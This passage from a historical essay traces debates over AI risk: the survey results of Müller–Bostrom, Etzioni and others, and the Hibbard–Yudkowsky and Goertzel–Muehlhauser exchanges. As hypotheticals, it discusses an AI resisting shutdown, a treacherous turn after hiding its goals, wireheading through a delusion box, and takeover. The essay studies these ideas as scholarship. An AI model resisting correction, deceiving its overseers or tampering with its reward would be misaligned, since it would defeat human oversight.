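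In the best discussion of Hayes's answers, one commenter agreed with him that engineers could give an AI a narrow, limited goal. Another replied that even an AI for lighting a street might destroy humanity to make sure nobody ever switched it off. The first commenter sketched a safer design, in which the machine maximises *F* − *G*. *F* measures how well lit the street is. It stops rising once the light is good enough, and counts only the next five years, after which engineers review the system. *G* is a penalty for the resources the machine uses, and each extra unit adds more to it than the last. A machine with this goal would ignore most remote threats to the lamp, because dealing with them would raise *G* more than *F*.

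A third member objected that the machine could build a copy of itself without the budget. The designer answered that this would also count as using resources, and that although defining such use for a machine was hard, an AI clever enough to make these plans would presumably already have the concept. The objector found this plausible. However, a machine can understand what its designers meant by a budget and still follow the faulty version they gave it. Still, an answer from a researcher whom another commenter had called "the most clueless of the bunch" had started a discussion of how to design a safe machine.

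Several members worried about how the emails might affect the researchers. Shulman warned in June 2011 that unsolicited emails and criticism from laymen could sour people on the subject before they had seen a proper account of it, such as the book Bostrom was writing. Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, feared that Kruel's questions might mainly make researchers "less receptive to serious arguments". He recommended merging four of the questions into something less loaded. Another critic wrote that Kruel did not understand the Singularity Institute's claims and sounded like a crank. This critic had also heard that the institute was quietly approaching some of the more influential groups itself.

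The researchers could read the comments, which was part of the problem. Kruel passed on remarks from several respondents. One wrote, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot." Another joked that, given the comments, it might be better not to answer at all. A third had enjoyed the discussion.

A member had used that word in the thread about Schmidhuber. An anonymous expert there had said that the biggest risk from AI was that people would come to depend on it and lose their mental abilities, as satellite navigation had already made them worse at using maps. A commenter called the expert an idiot. Shulman replied that there was no need to insult people, who might read the comment and be offended. He also said that a brief email from a stranger would not make anyone think very hard, and that it was unfair to judge scientists by their answers to one. In the comments on XiXiDu's post, the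 insult has a score of −12 and Shulman's rebuke has 30, so most voters sided with Shulman.

Another member concluded from the replies that LessWrong was far above the level of most experts. A user called jsteinhardt suggested that LessWrong might simply be bad at identifying experts. He wrote that many graduate students in his laboratory understood Bayesian reasoning and decision theory, two popular subjects on the forum, much better than most of its members did. He was apparently the Jacob Steinhardt who went with Karnofsky to question MIRI in 2013.

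Kruel defended the project by saying that researchers who had at least heard of the risks might think twice if they noticed something dramatic in their work. One professor had told him that the subject was important and that he would now research it. Kruel did not name the professor, so it is impossible to check whether he did the research.

### Littman's later statements

Littman, a sceptic, continued to comment on AI risk for years after Kruel's interview, so readers can follow how his opinion developed. His group often used robots to demonstrate its learning algorithms, and in the interview he was most irritated that someone always asked afterwards whether this was the first step towards Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He thought that people were already "hypersensitive" to the risks and lacked the technical knowledge to evaluate them. But he wanted the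 public to know enough to ask intelligent questions, rather than have scientists simply assure everyone that all was well, as McAllester's subgroup on the AAAI panel had come close to recommending.

He also doubted the value of his own predictions. He had asked colleagues similar questions while teaching at Princeton in 2001, and concluded that such surveys are better evidence of researchers' states of mind than of the future. Alongside his dates, he joked that by 2050 someone would also have shown that P equals NP, which would mean that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose answers it can quickly check. When a reader asked about the joke, he explained that he had once plotted the improvement in algorithms for a famous hard problem and extended the line. He said he didn't put much trust in such graphs but found them fun to think about.

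In May 2015 Ramez Naam, writing for The Libertarian Republic, asked Littman and three other AI researchers about warnings from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. Littman said that "dread predictions of computers suddenly waking up and turning on us" were unrealistic (Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*). This answers the people who asked him about Skynet, but it doesn't address Omohundro's or Bostrom's arguments.

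Littman explained his reasons more fully in July 2017 to Jeff Kaufman, who was interviewing researchers to assess the risk from superintelligence. *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017) summarises the discussion. Littman thought that people would probably build human-level AI eventually, but that it was many conceptual breakthroughs away. He had become less impressed with deep learning since he began working with it, because results often depended on setting many parameters within the right range. He saw no way to work productively on the risk until those breakthroughs came.

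He also worried that AI risk researchers were drawing conclusions that were consistent with one another but had not been tested against the world. He gave MIRI's work as an example, though he was not trying to single it out. In 2011 he had argued that a superhuman intelligence could not get far by introspection, and he now applied the same argument to the small group of theorists who feared such machines. In an email afterwards he wrote that it was a mistake to treat intelligence as a physical quantity, like energy or gravity, and to assume that more computing power would produce much more of it.

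To find out how much Littman's view depended on the missing breakthroughs, Kaufman asked what he would want people to work on if AGI needed only more engineering of existing techniques. Littman found this hard to imagine because it was so far from what he believed. He thought he probably still would not put loss of control among the most urgent problems, but he was unsure. His scepticism therefore rested mainly on his belief that AGI was distant, and he had thought much less about whether it would be safe if it arrived.

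They also discussed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and others, which Littman had skimmed. He thought that getting better at telling machines what people care about was a great research problem, and he was working on it himself. By then he and the AI risk thinkers were interested in the same problem for different reasons. Littman valued the work for existing machines and did not see how it could help with a future AGI whose design nobody knew.

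Littman was still trying to calm people's fears about AI in 2025, when it was far more capable than in 2011. He had directed the division of the US National Science Foundation responsible for AI research, and Brown University had made him its first associate provost for AI. In Amii's podcast *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), he said people were in charge: "Programs are not in charge, they're programs." He said AI was neither magic nor "an evil spirit", and he used jokes and songs to make it less frightening. He was still working on ways for people to communicate their goals to machines.

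## Surveys of AI researchers' opinions

In June 2011, Robin Hanson said that nearly all senior AI researchers thought a sudden takeoff was very unlikely, and Yudkowsky asked to see the poll. Nobody had yet surveyed a defined group of leading researchers on this question. Kruel's interviews, which began that year, could not substitute for such a survey, and the only recent polls covered attendees of particular conferences.

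### Polls of conference audiences

In March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, the AGI researchers' annual conference. The group included six doctoral students, four faculty members and a patent attorney, and all but four said they were doing AI research (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*). The median estimates gave AI an even chance of passing the Turing test (conversing well enough to pass for a person) by 2040 and of doing Nobel-quality research by 2045. Four of the 21 put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity above 60%, whether an open-source project, the US military or a company built the AGI. Several others feared the people who would control an AGI more than the AGI itself.

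The Future of Humanity Institute polled the audience at its own conference in January 2011. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports responses from 35 people, about 41% of those present. The median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Many respondents gave high probabilities to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one.

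People who think AGI is impossible or centuries away have little reason to attend a conference about building it, so a poll of attendees misses most of them. In *AGI-09 Survey*, AI Impacts judged the AGI-09 audience "highly selected for being optimistic" about timing. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking their own results "with a large grain of salt" for a similar reason. They found no significant differences between the philosophers, computer scientists and AI researchers in their audience. Attendance may have influenced answers more than profession did, though 35 forms are too few to rule out a difference between professions.

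A 2006 poll at Dartmouth College, on the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that named the field, surveyed a more conventional group of AI researchers. Asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said in more than 50 years and 41% said never. Goertzel and his co-authors cited this poll and wrote that their own results agreed with it "in broad terms". That is hard to accept when 82% of the Dartmouth respondents thought it would take more than 50 years or never happen. "Every aspect" was a stricter test than most, but the gap between the two surveys is too wide for the wording to be the obvious explanation. The journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), concluded only that people should seriously consider human-level AI in the near term.

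### Müller and Bostrom's survey

The survey that both sides later argued over was larger and included people with no evident interest in AGI. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported answers that they had gathered between November 2012 and mid-2013 from four groups:

- **PT-AI:** people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller, a philosopher, had organised in Thessaloniki. Most did no technical work.
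- **AGI:** people at two linked conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one on building AGI and the other on its risks.
- **EETN:** members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- **TOP100:** the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine.

Müller and Bostrom avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which they thought would associate the questionnaire with one camp. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. After a warm-up question about promising research methods, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine. For the next two questions, they were asked to assume that it would exist at some point. They estimated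 how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that, and within 30 years. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Asked | Answered | High-level machine intelligence (10% / 50% / 90%) | Superintelligence within 2 / 30 years | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
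|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 2023 / 2048 / 2080 | 10% / 60% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 2022 / 2040 / 2065 | 15% / 90% | 12% | 24% |
| EETN | about 250 | 26 | 2020 / 2050 / 2093 | 5% / 55% | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 2024 / 2050 / 2070 | 5% / 50% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2022 / 2040 / 2075 | 10% / 75% | 13% | 18% |

The years and the chances of superintelligence are medians, and the last two columns are means.

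Müller and Bostrom based their summary on the pooled figures in the bottom row. They wrote that experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at 31%, which "should be reason enough" to research the subject before it was too late. But 115 of the 170 answers came from the two conference groups, including 72 from the AGI conferences. The pooled even-odds date of 2040 is the same as the AGI group's, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050.

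The most-cited authors (the TOP100 group) put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at 21%, compared with 31% for the whole sample, and the chance of existential catastrophe at 8%, compared with 18%. They gave superintelligence a 50% chance of following within 30 years, compared with 75%. Their date for a 50% chance of machines matching people at work was ten years later than the whole sample's, but their date for a 90% chance was five years earlier. So they disagreed with the AGI researchers less about when machines would match people than about what would happen next. In the AGI group, 46% thought that copying a human brain into a computer might contribute most to building such machines, while nobody in the TOP100 group chose it.

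The survey also partly answers Yudkowsky's 2011 question. The median respondent among the most-cited authors saw a 5% chance of superintelligence within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and even the AGI group's median was only 15%. Hanson was roughly right about what senior researchers believed, though they were much less sure that superintelligence would not follow within 30 years.

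An 8% chance of existential catastrophe is still far from a dismissal of the risk, but it is an average over at most 29 people, so one person answering 100% instead of zero would raise it by more than three points. Müller and Bostrom did not publish medians for this question. They also left "never" answers out of the average dates. Seven people said that the chance of high-level machine intelligence would never reach 50%, and 28 that it would never reach 90%, so the 90% dates would probably be later if those answers were included. About 30 people chose the option that no method would ever contribute to high-level machine intelligence, yet only two answered "never" for a 10% chance. Some of the 30 may have skipped the date questions, or may not have meant the option literally.

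### Who refused, and why

Seventy-one of the 100 most-cited authors did not answer. Müller and Bostrom worried that people who found the idea unlikely or confused would be the least willing to reply. They printed, as typical, a refusal from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI's ambitions since the 1960s and had been a keynote speaker at Müller's 2011 conference. Dreyfus wrote, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", and added that talk of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". Another expert complained of not knowing what a "typical human" was, but eventually agreed to answer.

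Müller and Bostrom had tried to prevent such refusals by asking people in the invitation to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided. They had also kept loaded terms out of the questions. But the invitation may have put some of these people off, because it gave the full title of Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, in which the results would appear.

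To learn whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 28 of them and pressed them to reply, and three did. The two from the TOP100 group expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's average, so Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates. They acknowledged that two people were too few to settle this. The check also could not capture the views of someone like Dreyfus, who rejected the question and would not have given any date.

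Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, did answer the survey. In a signed comment in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, he called recent successes such as self-driving cars "both exciting and somewhat concerning", and said scientists and policymakers would have to consider how to bring them into society in a positive way. He did not mention superintelligence in the comment. It dates from the time of the survey, whereas his later slides described researchers' growing concern in hindsight.

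The AI risk thinkers did not use the survey to argue that AI was coming soon. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that he thought the survey's medians put too little probability on later dates. Two advocates of safety research likewise wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that they both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted safety research to begin early because they expected it to take several decades.

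### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Oren Etzioni, who had already criticised Bostrom's book in a 2014 essay, did not trust these numbers and ran his own poll. In March 2016, the AAAI sent it to 193 of its Fellows, people it honours for long and significant contributions to AI. Its only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the 80 answers: none said within 10 years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never.

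Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He combined the last two groups and concluded that 92% of the Fellows considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He also printed some of the Fellows' comments, and BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reproduced several of them. One Fellow expected superintelligence to take centuries, "but not never". Another called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the Donald Trump of AI.

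Stuart Russell, one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", was surprised to find himself counted among the unworried. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the most-cited authors who replied had given at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad effect. Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two polls agreed about timing. The most-cited authors had given even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2050, with superintelligence to follow, so most of them would presumably have chosen "more than 25 years" in 2016 as well.

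Etzioni's headline follows from his data only if a danger more than 25 years away is not a threat. The two sides disagreed about that premise, and neither poll had tested it. Dafoe and Russell replied that by this reasoning people should also ignore climate change. They recalled that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent scientist can be badly wrong about timing. But someone who thought, as Littman did, that AI research could not yet help with machines of an unknown design could accept this and still see nothing useful to do.

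Dafoe and Russell also overstated their case in places. They suggested that Etzioni could have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", but respondents who chose a date range did not necessarily think it was inevitable. Their figure of more than half included people who expected an effect only bad on balance, and it came from at most 29 people, while Etzioni had 80 respondents.

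The shares who said "never" are harder to reconcile. A quarter of Etzioni's respondents gave that answer, but only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's said that high-level machine intelligence would never reach a 50% probability. Etzioni asked about a much more capable machine, which could explain the difference. Or sceptics may have been more willing to answer a single question from their own society than a questionnaire from Bostrom. If so, Müller and Bostrom were right to worry about who refused, but the polls differ in too many ways to tell.

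In a response printed below the reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump and said Bostrom had accepted his apology by email. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still held that scientists should judge claims about risk by data, and that his poll had provided such data.

### Whether researchers knew the arguments

Neither poll included a question about whether respondents had read the arguments that AI could be dangerous. Müller and Bostrom came closest by asking respondents to rate their expertise on the survey's questions from 0 to 9. The average was 5.85, slightly below the average of 6.26 for their expertise in technical work in AI. Researchers who had never heard of Omohundro could still rate themselves highly on the survey's questions because they knew how fast the field was moving.

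Computer scientists had opinions about machines taking over decades before Yudkowsky or Bostrom wrote on the subject. In 1972 the AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, and Müller and Bostrom later reprinted the results. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines, about half called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

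*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) was the first study to measure directly how well researchers know the arguments about AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and received 111 answers. Asked about "instrumental convergence", the later name for Omohundro's point about AI drives, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, but the detailed results contradict this.) For "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, 77% knew at most the name.

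Field found that people who knew these terms were more worried, and suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The sample also included AI safety researchers, who know the terms and are professionally concerned with the risks. Field gave each participant a short text to read, in some cases Russell's account of the problem, and their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but unfamiliarity with the argument does not seem to be the whole explanation. In addition, 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation, so some participants evidently accepted the idea without knowing the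 term for it.

A much larger survey had similar results. In 2023 AI Impacts received responses from 2,778 researchers, after sending an invitation that did not mention risk. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, was 5% both for the whole sample and for those who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Tom Dietterich, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel who later became the society's president, argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking for such a probability itself promotes the idea of an existential threat, much as Dreyfus had complained a decade earlier.

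Nobody measured how many researchers knew the arguments in 2012. The share was probably smaller than in Field's sample, since *Superintelligence* had not come out yet and hardly anyone worked on the subject.

Expert forecasts now concern much nearer dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. "Q3.5 Timelines Update", published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

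## Written debates with AI researchers, 2001 to 2012

Between 2001 and 2012, a few people who built or studied AI argued with the AI risk thinkers in writing, some for years. The longest debate was between Bill Hibbard and Yudkowsky.

### Hibbard's proposal and the politics of AI

The debate grew out of Hibbard's (2001) column *Super-intelligent Machines*, published in a computer graphics magazine. Hibbard expected people to build intelligent machines within about 100 years, and much more intelligent ones soon afterwards. He thought these machines would be dangerous without the right values, and that Asimov's laws would not help because rules are always ambiguous. He worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

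Hibbard proposed giving machines their values in two stages. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex ones, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. He saw that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die, so he wanted it to care about each person, as a mother does about each of her children.

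Hibbard and Yudkowsky agreed that superintelligence was coming and that someone had to decide its values before it arrived. They disagreed about who was likely to get this wrong. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (May 2003), Hibbard criticized the Singularity Institute (SIAI) for ignoring politics. He argued that companies would build machines that valued profit and governments would build machines that valued power, whatever their researchers wanted, and that only a public movement and a regulator could stop them. He also objected that the institute's guidelines used words such as "valid" and "good" without defining them, so a company could interpret them to suit itself.

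Yudkowsky replied the next day. He admitted that the guidelines were incomplete, but rejected Hibbard's assumptions that anyone could give an AI any values they liked and that an official could inspect a design and tell whether it was safe. Yudkowsky believed that nobody yet knew how to give an AI any values reliably. He argued that a company that tried to build a profit-seeking superintelligence would not get its profits, because the machine would do something else and probably kill everyone. He described people who competed over an AI's values as "fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

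Later that month Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the odds, which he said no advocate of regulation had ever done. Hibbard answered that his case rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation, and he drafted a rule. Ben Goertzel, who was following the discussion, traced the dispute to how fast each side expected AI to arrive. This was a good explanation, because regulators will be too late if one project can go from a clever idea to superintelligence in days, but they have a chance to act if many organisations improve their machines over decades.

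By 2005 the institute had a new theory, in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, considered it an improvement and similar to his own proposal. He doubted that the institute could build AI before Google or the US Department of Defense did. If the institute succeeded, he expected the government to take over the project, much as it had suppressed a Wisconsin professor's encryption device in the 1970s.

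He also argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem was an obstacle to proving that an AI would keep its goals. This was one of his weaker points, because the theorem shows that a consistent mathematical system rich enough for arithmetic contains some true statements it cannot prove, but not that a particular statement about a particular program is one of them.

### The smiley-face argument

Yudkowsky's main objection to Hibbard's design was technical. In May 2003 he wrote that a machine that valued signs of happiness could meet its goal by giving people a drug that made them euphoric, or by making "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the design would seem to work as long as the machine was too weak to replace people or calculated that it would lose a fight with them. Bostrom's treacherous turn, described eleven years later in *Superintelligence*, rests on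 the same idea.

Hibbard replied that a machine that pursued an immediate signal would not be intelligent. He argued that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world and learn that happiness depends on family, freedom, health and meaningful work. He used himself as an example, saying that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording. His example shows that a simple reward can grow into concern for a person, but not that this happens in every intelligent learner, and some intelligent people do take drugs for pleasure.

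The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his chapter on AI as a global risk. The draft used Hibbard's column as an example of technical failure and compared it to a well-known story about the US Army, which Yudkowsky warned in a note might be apocryphal. In the story, researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs, but the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise clouds. Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's machine would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

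In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) said Yudkowsky had contradicted himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human being. Hibbard had also proposed reinforcement learning, not the Army's kind of network. Reinforcement learning specifies only that rewards guide the machine's learning, and leaves open how it learns.

Yudkowsky's fullest answer separates telling two things apart from classifying them as someone intended. Suppose the machine trains on three human smiles, labelled as good examples, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled as bad ones. Two rules fit these labels perfectly:

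- **Rule A:** a good example is a smiling human.
- **Rule B:** a good example is anything shaped like a smile.

Later the machine comes across smiley faces, which were not in its training data. It can easily see that they are not people. But if it learned rule B, it will still count them as good, and more intelligence will only help it make more of them. Its trainers could correct it while it is still weak, but they won't see the mistake then, because it can't yet fill a galaxy with smiley faces. By the time it can, it is too powerful to correct.

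Hibbard answered that people agree very widely on what counts as human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". In 2004 he had already replaced the hard-wired recognition in his first design with a version that kept learning from people's agreement. But Hibbard's condition assumes much of what Yudkowsky doubted, because a machine rewarded for agreement still has to classify some things as agreement. Yudkowsky suggested that it might count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement.

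Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange, because Hibbard kept answering Yudkowsky's doubt about the machine's goals with a claim about its knowledge. But Hibbard had reason to complain about how Yudkowsky argued. Yudkowsky told him that he did not think reinforcement learning could produce intelligence at all, so in Yudkowsky's own view the dangerous machine could not exist. Yudkowsky also had no working alternative. When Hibbard asked about *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky could not think of any major positive proposal in it that he still considered correct.

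The correspondence also shows why Yudkowsky chose to criticise Hibbard. His editors had asked him to quote named people, and most of the researchers he disagreed with had made their arguments only in conversation or by email. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he would have preferred to criticise AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, but that explaining it would take too much space. He offered to link to any reply, and the published chapter links to one in a footnote. He quoted Hibbard's proposal again in *Magical Categories*, an essay for the blog Overcoming Bias.

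### How Hibbard changed his approach

Hibbard began to revise his design after the 2011 conference of AGI researchers, where Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter what it observes. An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to maximise its total future reward, which it receives from outside along with its observations. Given a delusion box, it can set every reward to the maximum and ignore the world. Researchers call this "wireheading", after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

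Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed a way around the problem. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its past observations and actions. It then scores each possible future by the state of the modelled environment rather than by the signal it expects to receive. The delusion box gets a low score because the model predicts that using it would produce pleasant signals but no improvement in the world.

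This depends on the model being accurate, and Hibbard acknowledged in his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that errors in the model would become errors in the agent's values. Tom Everitt and Hutter added in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that the agent will still choose to delude itself if the state being scored includes the reward after the agent has tampered with it. Designers therefore have to choose carefully which parts of the model to score.

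In April 2012, Muehlhauser began a public dialogue with Hibbard, *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012). Hibbard still argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed that it could, but answered that "capability does not imply motivation". He compared building a first superintelligence that cared about human values to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

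Hibbard then argued more narrowly that every reasonable person regards human extinction as about the worst possible outcome, so any sensible way of combining people's values would rule it out, even if it got other things wrong. Muehlhauser objected that some philosophers would prefer painless extinction to continued suffering, and Hibbard pointed out that they were a small minority. Muehlhauser also objected that nobody could yet define "human" precisely enough for a machine. This objection is more serious, because a machine with a slightly wrong definition could keep the wrong things alive. They stopped in July without agreeing. Hibbard put the difference down to intuition and admitted that he had no proof of a technical solution, but he remained more worried that a few rich people would own the machines.

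In September, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that his original idea would have failed, because the machine would maximise its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He credited Hutter and Daniel Dewey, another speaker at the 2011 conference, with describing the general problem. He called the smiley-face argument "now moot" but still thought Yudkowsky was wrong about the smiley faces. However, Yudkowsky had raised the possibility of drugging people into happiness in 2003, which is one way of making them easier to satisfy.

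He accepted the argument only after seeing a more formal version from researchers whose conference he attended. The institute gave his next paper a prize for the best AGI safety work at that year's conference and made him a research associate in December.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

The Singularity Institute helped fund OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project, in 2008, and for a time he was the institute's director of research. He wrote his October 2010 essay after admirers of the Singularity Institute filled his blog with comments saying that working on AGI without a proof of safety was equivalent to killing everyone. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published the essay.

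He called their belief the Scary Idea: anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He could not find the argument for it written down, so he assembled one from four claims:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into something with no respect for them.
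3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything but a provably friendly design will probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion followed from the premises. He found the first reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring empathy with it. He rejected the second because human values had changed throughout history and seemed robust to him. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before a machine had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected gradual progress up to that point. On the fourth, he thought nobody could estimate the odds before experimenting with early AGIs.

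He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would depend on current physics, which might be wrong, and on a precise definition of friendliness, which nobody had. He wanted researchers to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their behaviour, and then decide together whether to go further. He thought delay was harmful too, because AGI might cure diseases that were killing people every day.

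Some LessWrong members thought Goertzel had misunderstood the second premise. They thought the difficulty was getting human values into a machine in the first place, whether or not those values later drifted. Goertzel partly agreed. He wrote that human values were "nebulous and fuzzy" and that a machine would have to learn them by living with people. He concluded that a proof of safety was unrealistic, while his critics concluded that AGI was dangerous.

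Another member compared AGI to ordinary software, which nearly always fails in situations that nobody has tested. That is a good reason to expect mistakes, but Goertzel wanted to find them by testing weak systems first. His plan is reasonable if weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. It is much less reasonable if a hard takeoff leaves no time between weak and strong systems, or if an AI can make a treacherous turn.

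Members also disagreed about Goertzel's complaint that no clear written argument existed. One found the complaint odd because Goertzel's summary matched what the member had been reading on the site. Another replied that if nobody could refute the complaint with a single link, the institute should write the argument down as soon as possible.

### Muehlhauser's dialogues with Goertzel and Wang

Muehlhauser took up the complaint in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), beginning with what he and Goertzel agreed on. Both thought that AGI was likely this century, that it could be the best thing ever to happen to people or could destroy them, and that a good outcome would take careful effort. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, later accepted nearly the same list, depending on what "AGI" meant, and so did Hibbard. Goertzel and Wang accepted that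 the danger was real but did not think it was a reason to slow their own work.

Muehlhauser and Goertzel first seriously disagreed about a superintelligence whose goal was to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel thought that this goal was stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and therefore that a highly intelligent system free to revise its goals would be unlikely to end up with it. Muehlhauser replied that the goal was stupid only by human standards, and that the machine would have no reason to change it.

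Goertzel also made a more practical objection, that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so real intelligent systems would act partly on unconscious processes that let their goals drift. This challenges the assumption, shared by Omohundro and Bostrom, that an advanced AI will have a stable final goal to protect, though an AI whose goals drift would not necessarily be safe. Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument for his view, and said that Muehlhauser had none for the opposite view.

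He was less convincing about Omohundro's AI drives, which he thought would arise only among separate AIs that competed for resources. Omohundro's argument applies to a single system with almost any goal, even one without competitors.

Goertzel then described a 2010 class at Rutgers University in which Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute told his students that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a random mind would almost certainly be unfriendly. He answered that nobody planned to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human design, and then raise it carefully. According to Goertzel, she then argued only that the risk was not zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry. He said he had had much the same argument with Yudkowsky, Vassar and three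 others over the years.

He asked the institute to publish a rigorous argument, publicly reject the idea, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, "at least, not to my satisfaction". He promised to write up whatever he still believed after working through the argument. The concession matters more than anything he had told Karnofsky, because he made it to an AGI researcher who said he would give up his work if someone showed him that it would probably destroy humanity.

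Muehlhauser had already written an introductory paper with Salamon, but Goertzel agreed with most of it and found it unexciting. The institute's members were making a stronger claim in person than they defended in print. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "could" destroy everything people value, but Salamon had told Goertzel's students that destruction was almost certain.

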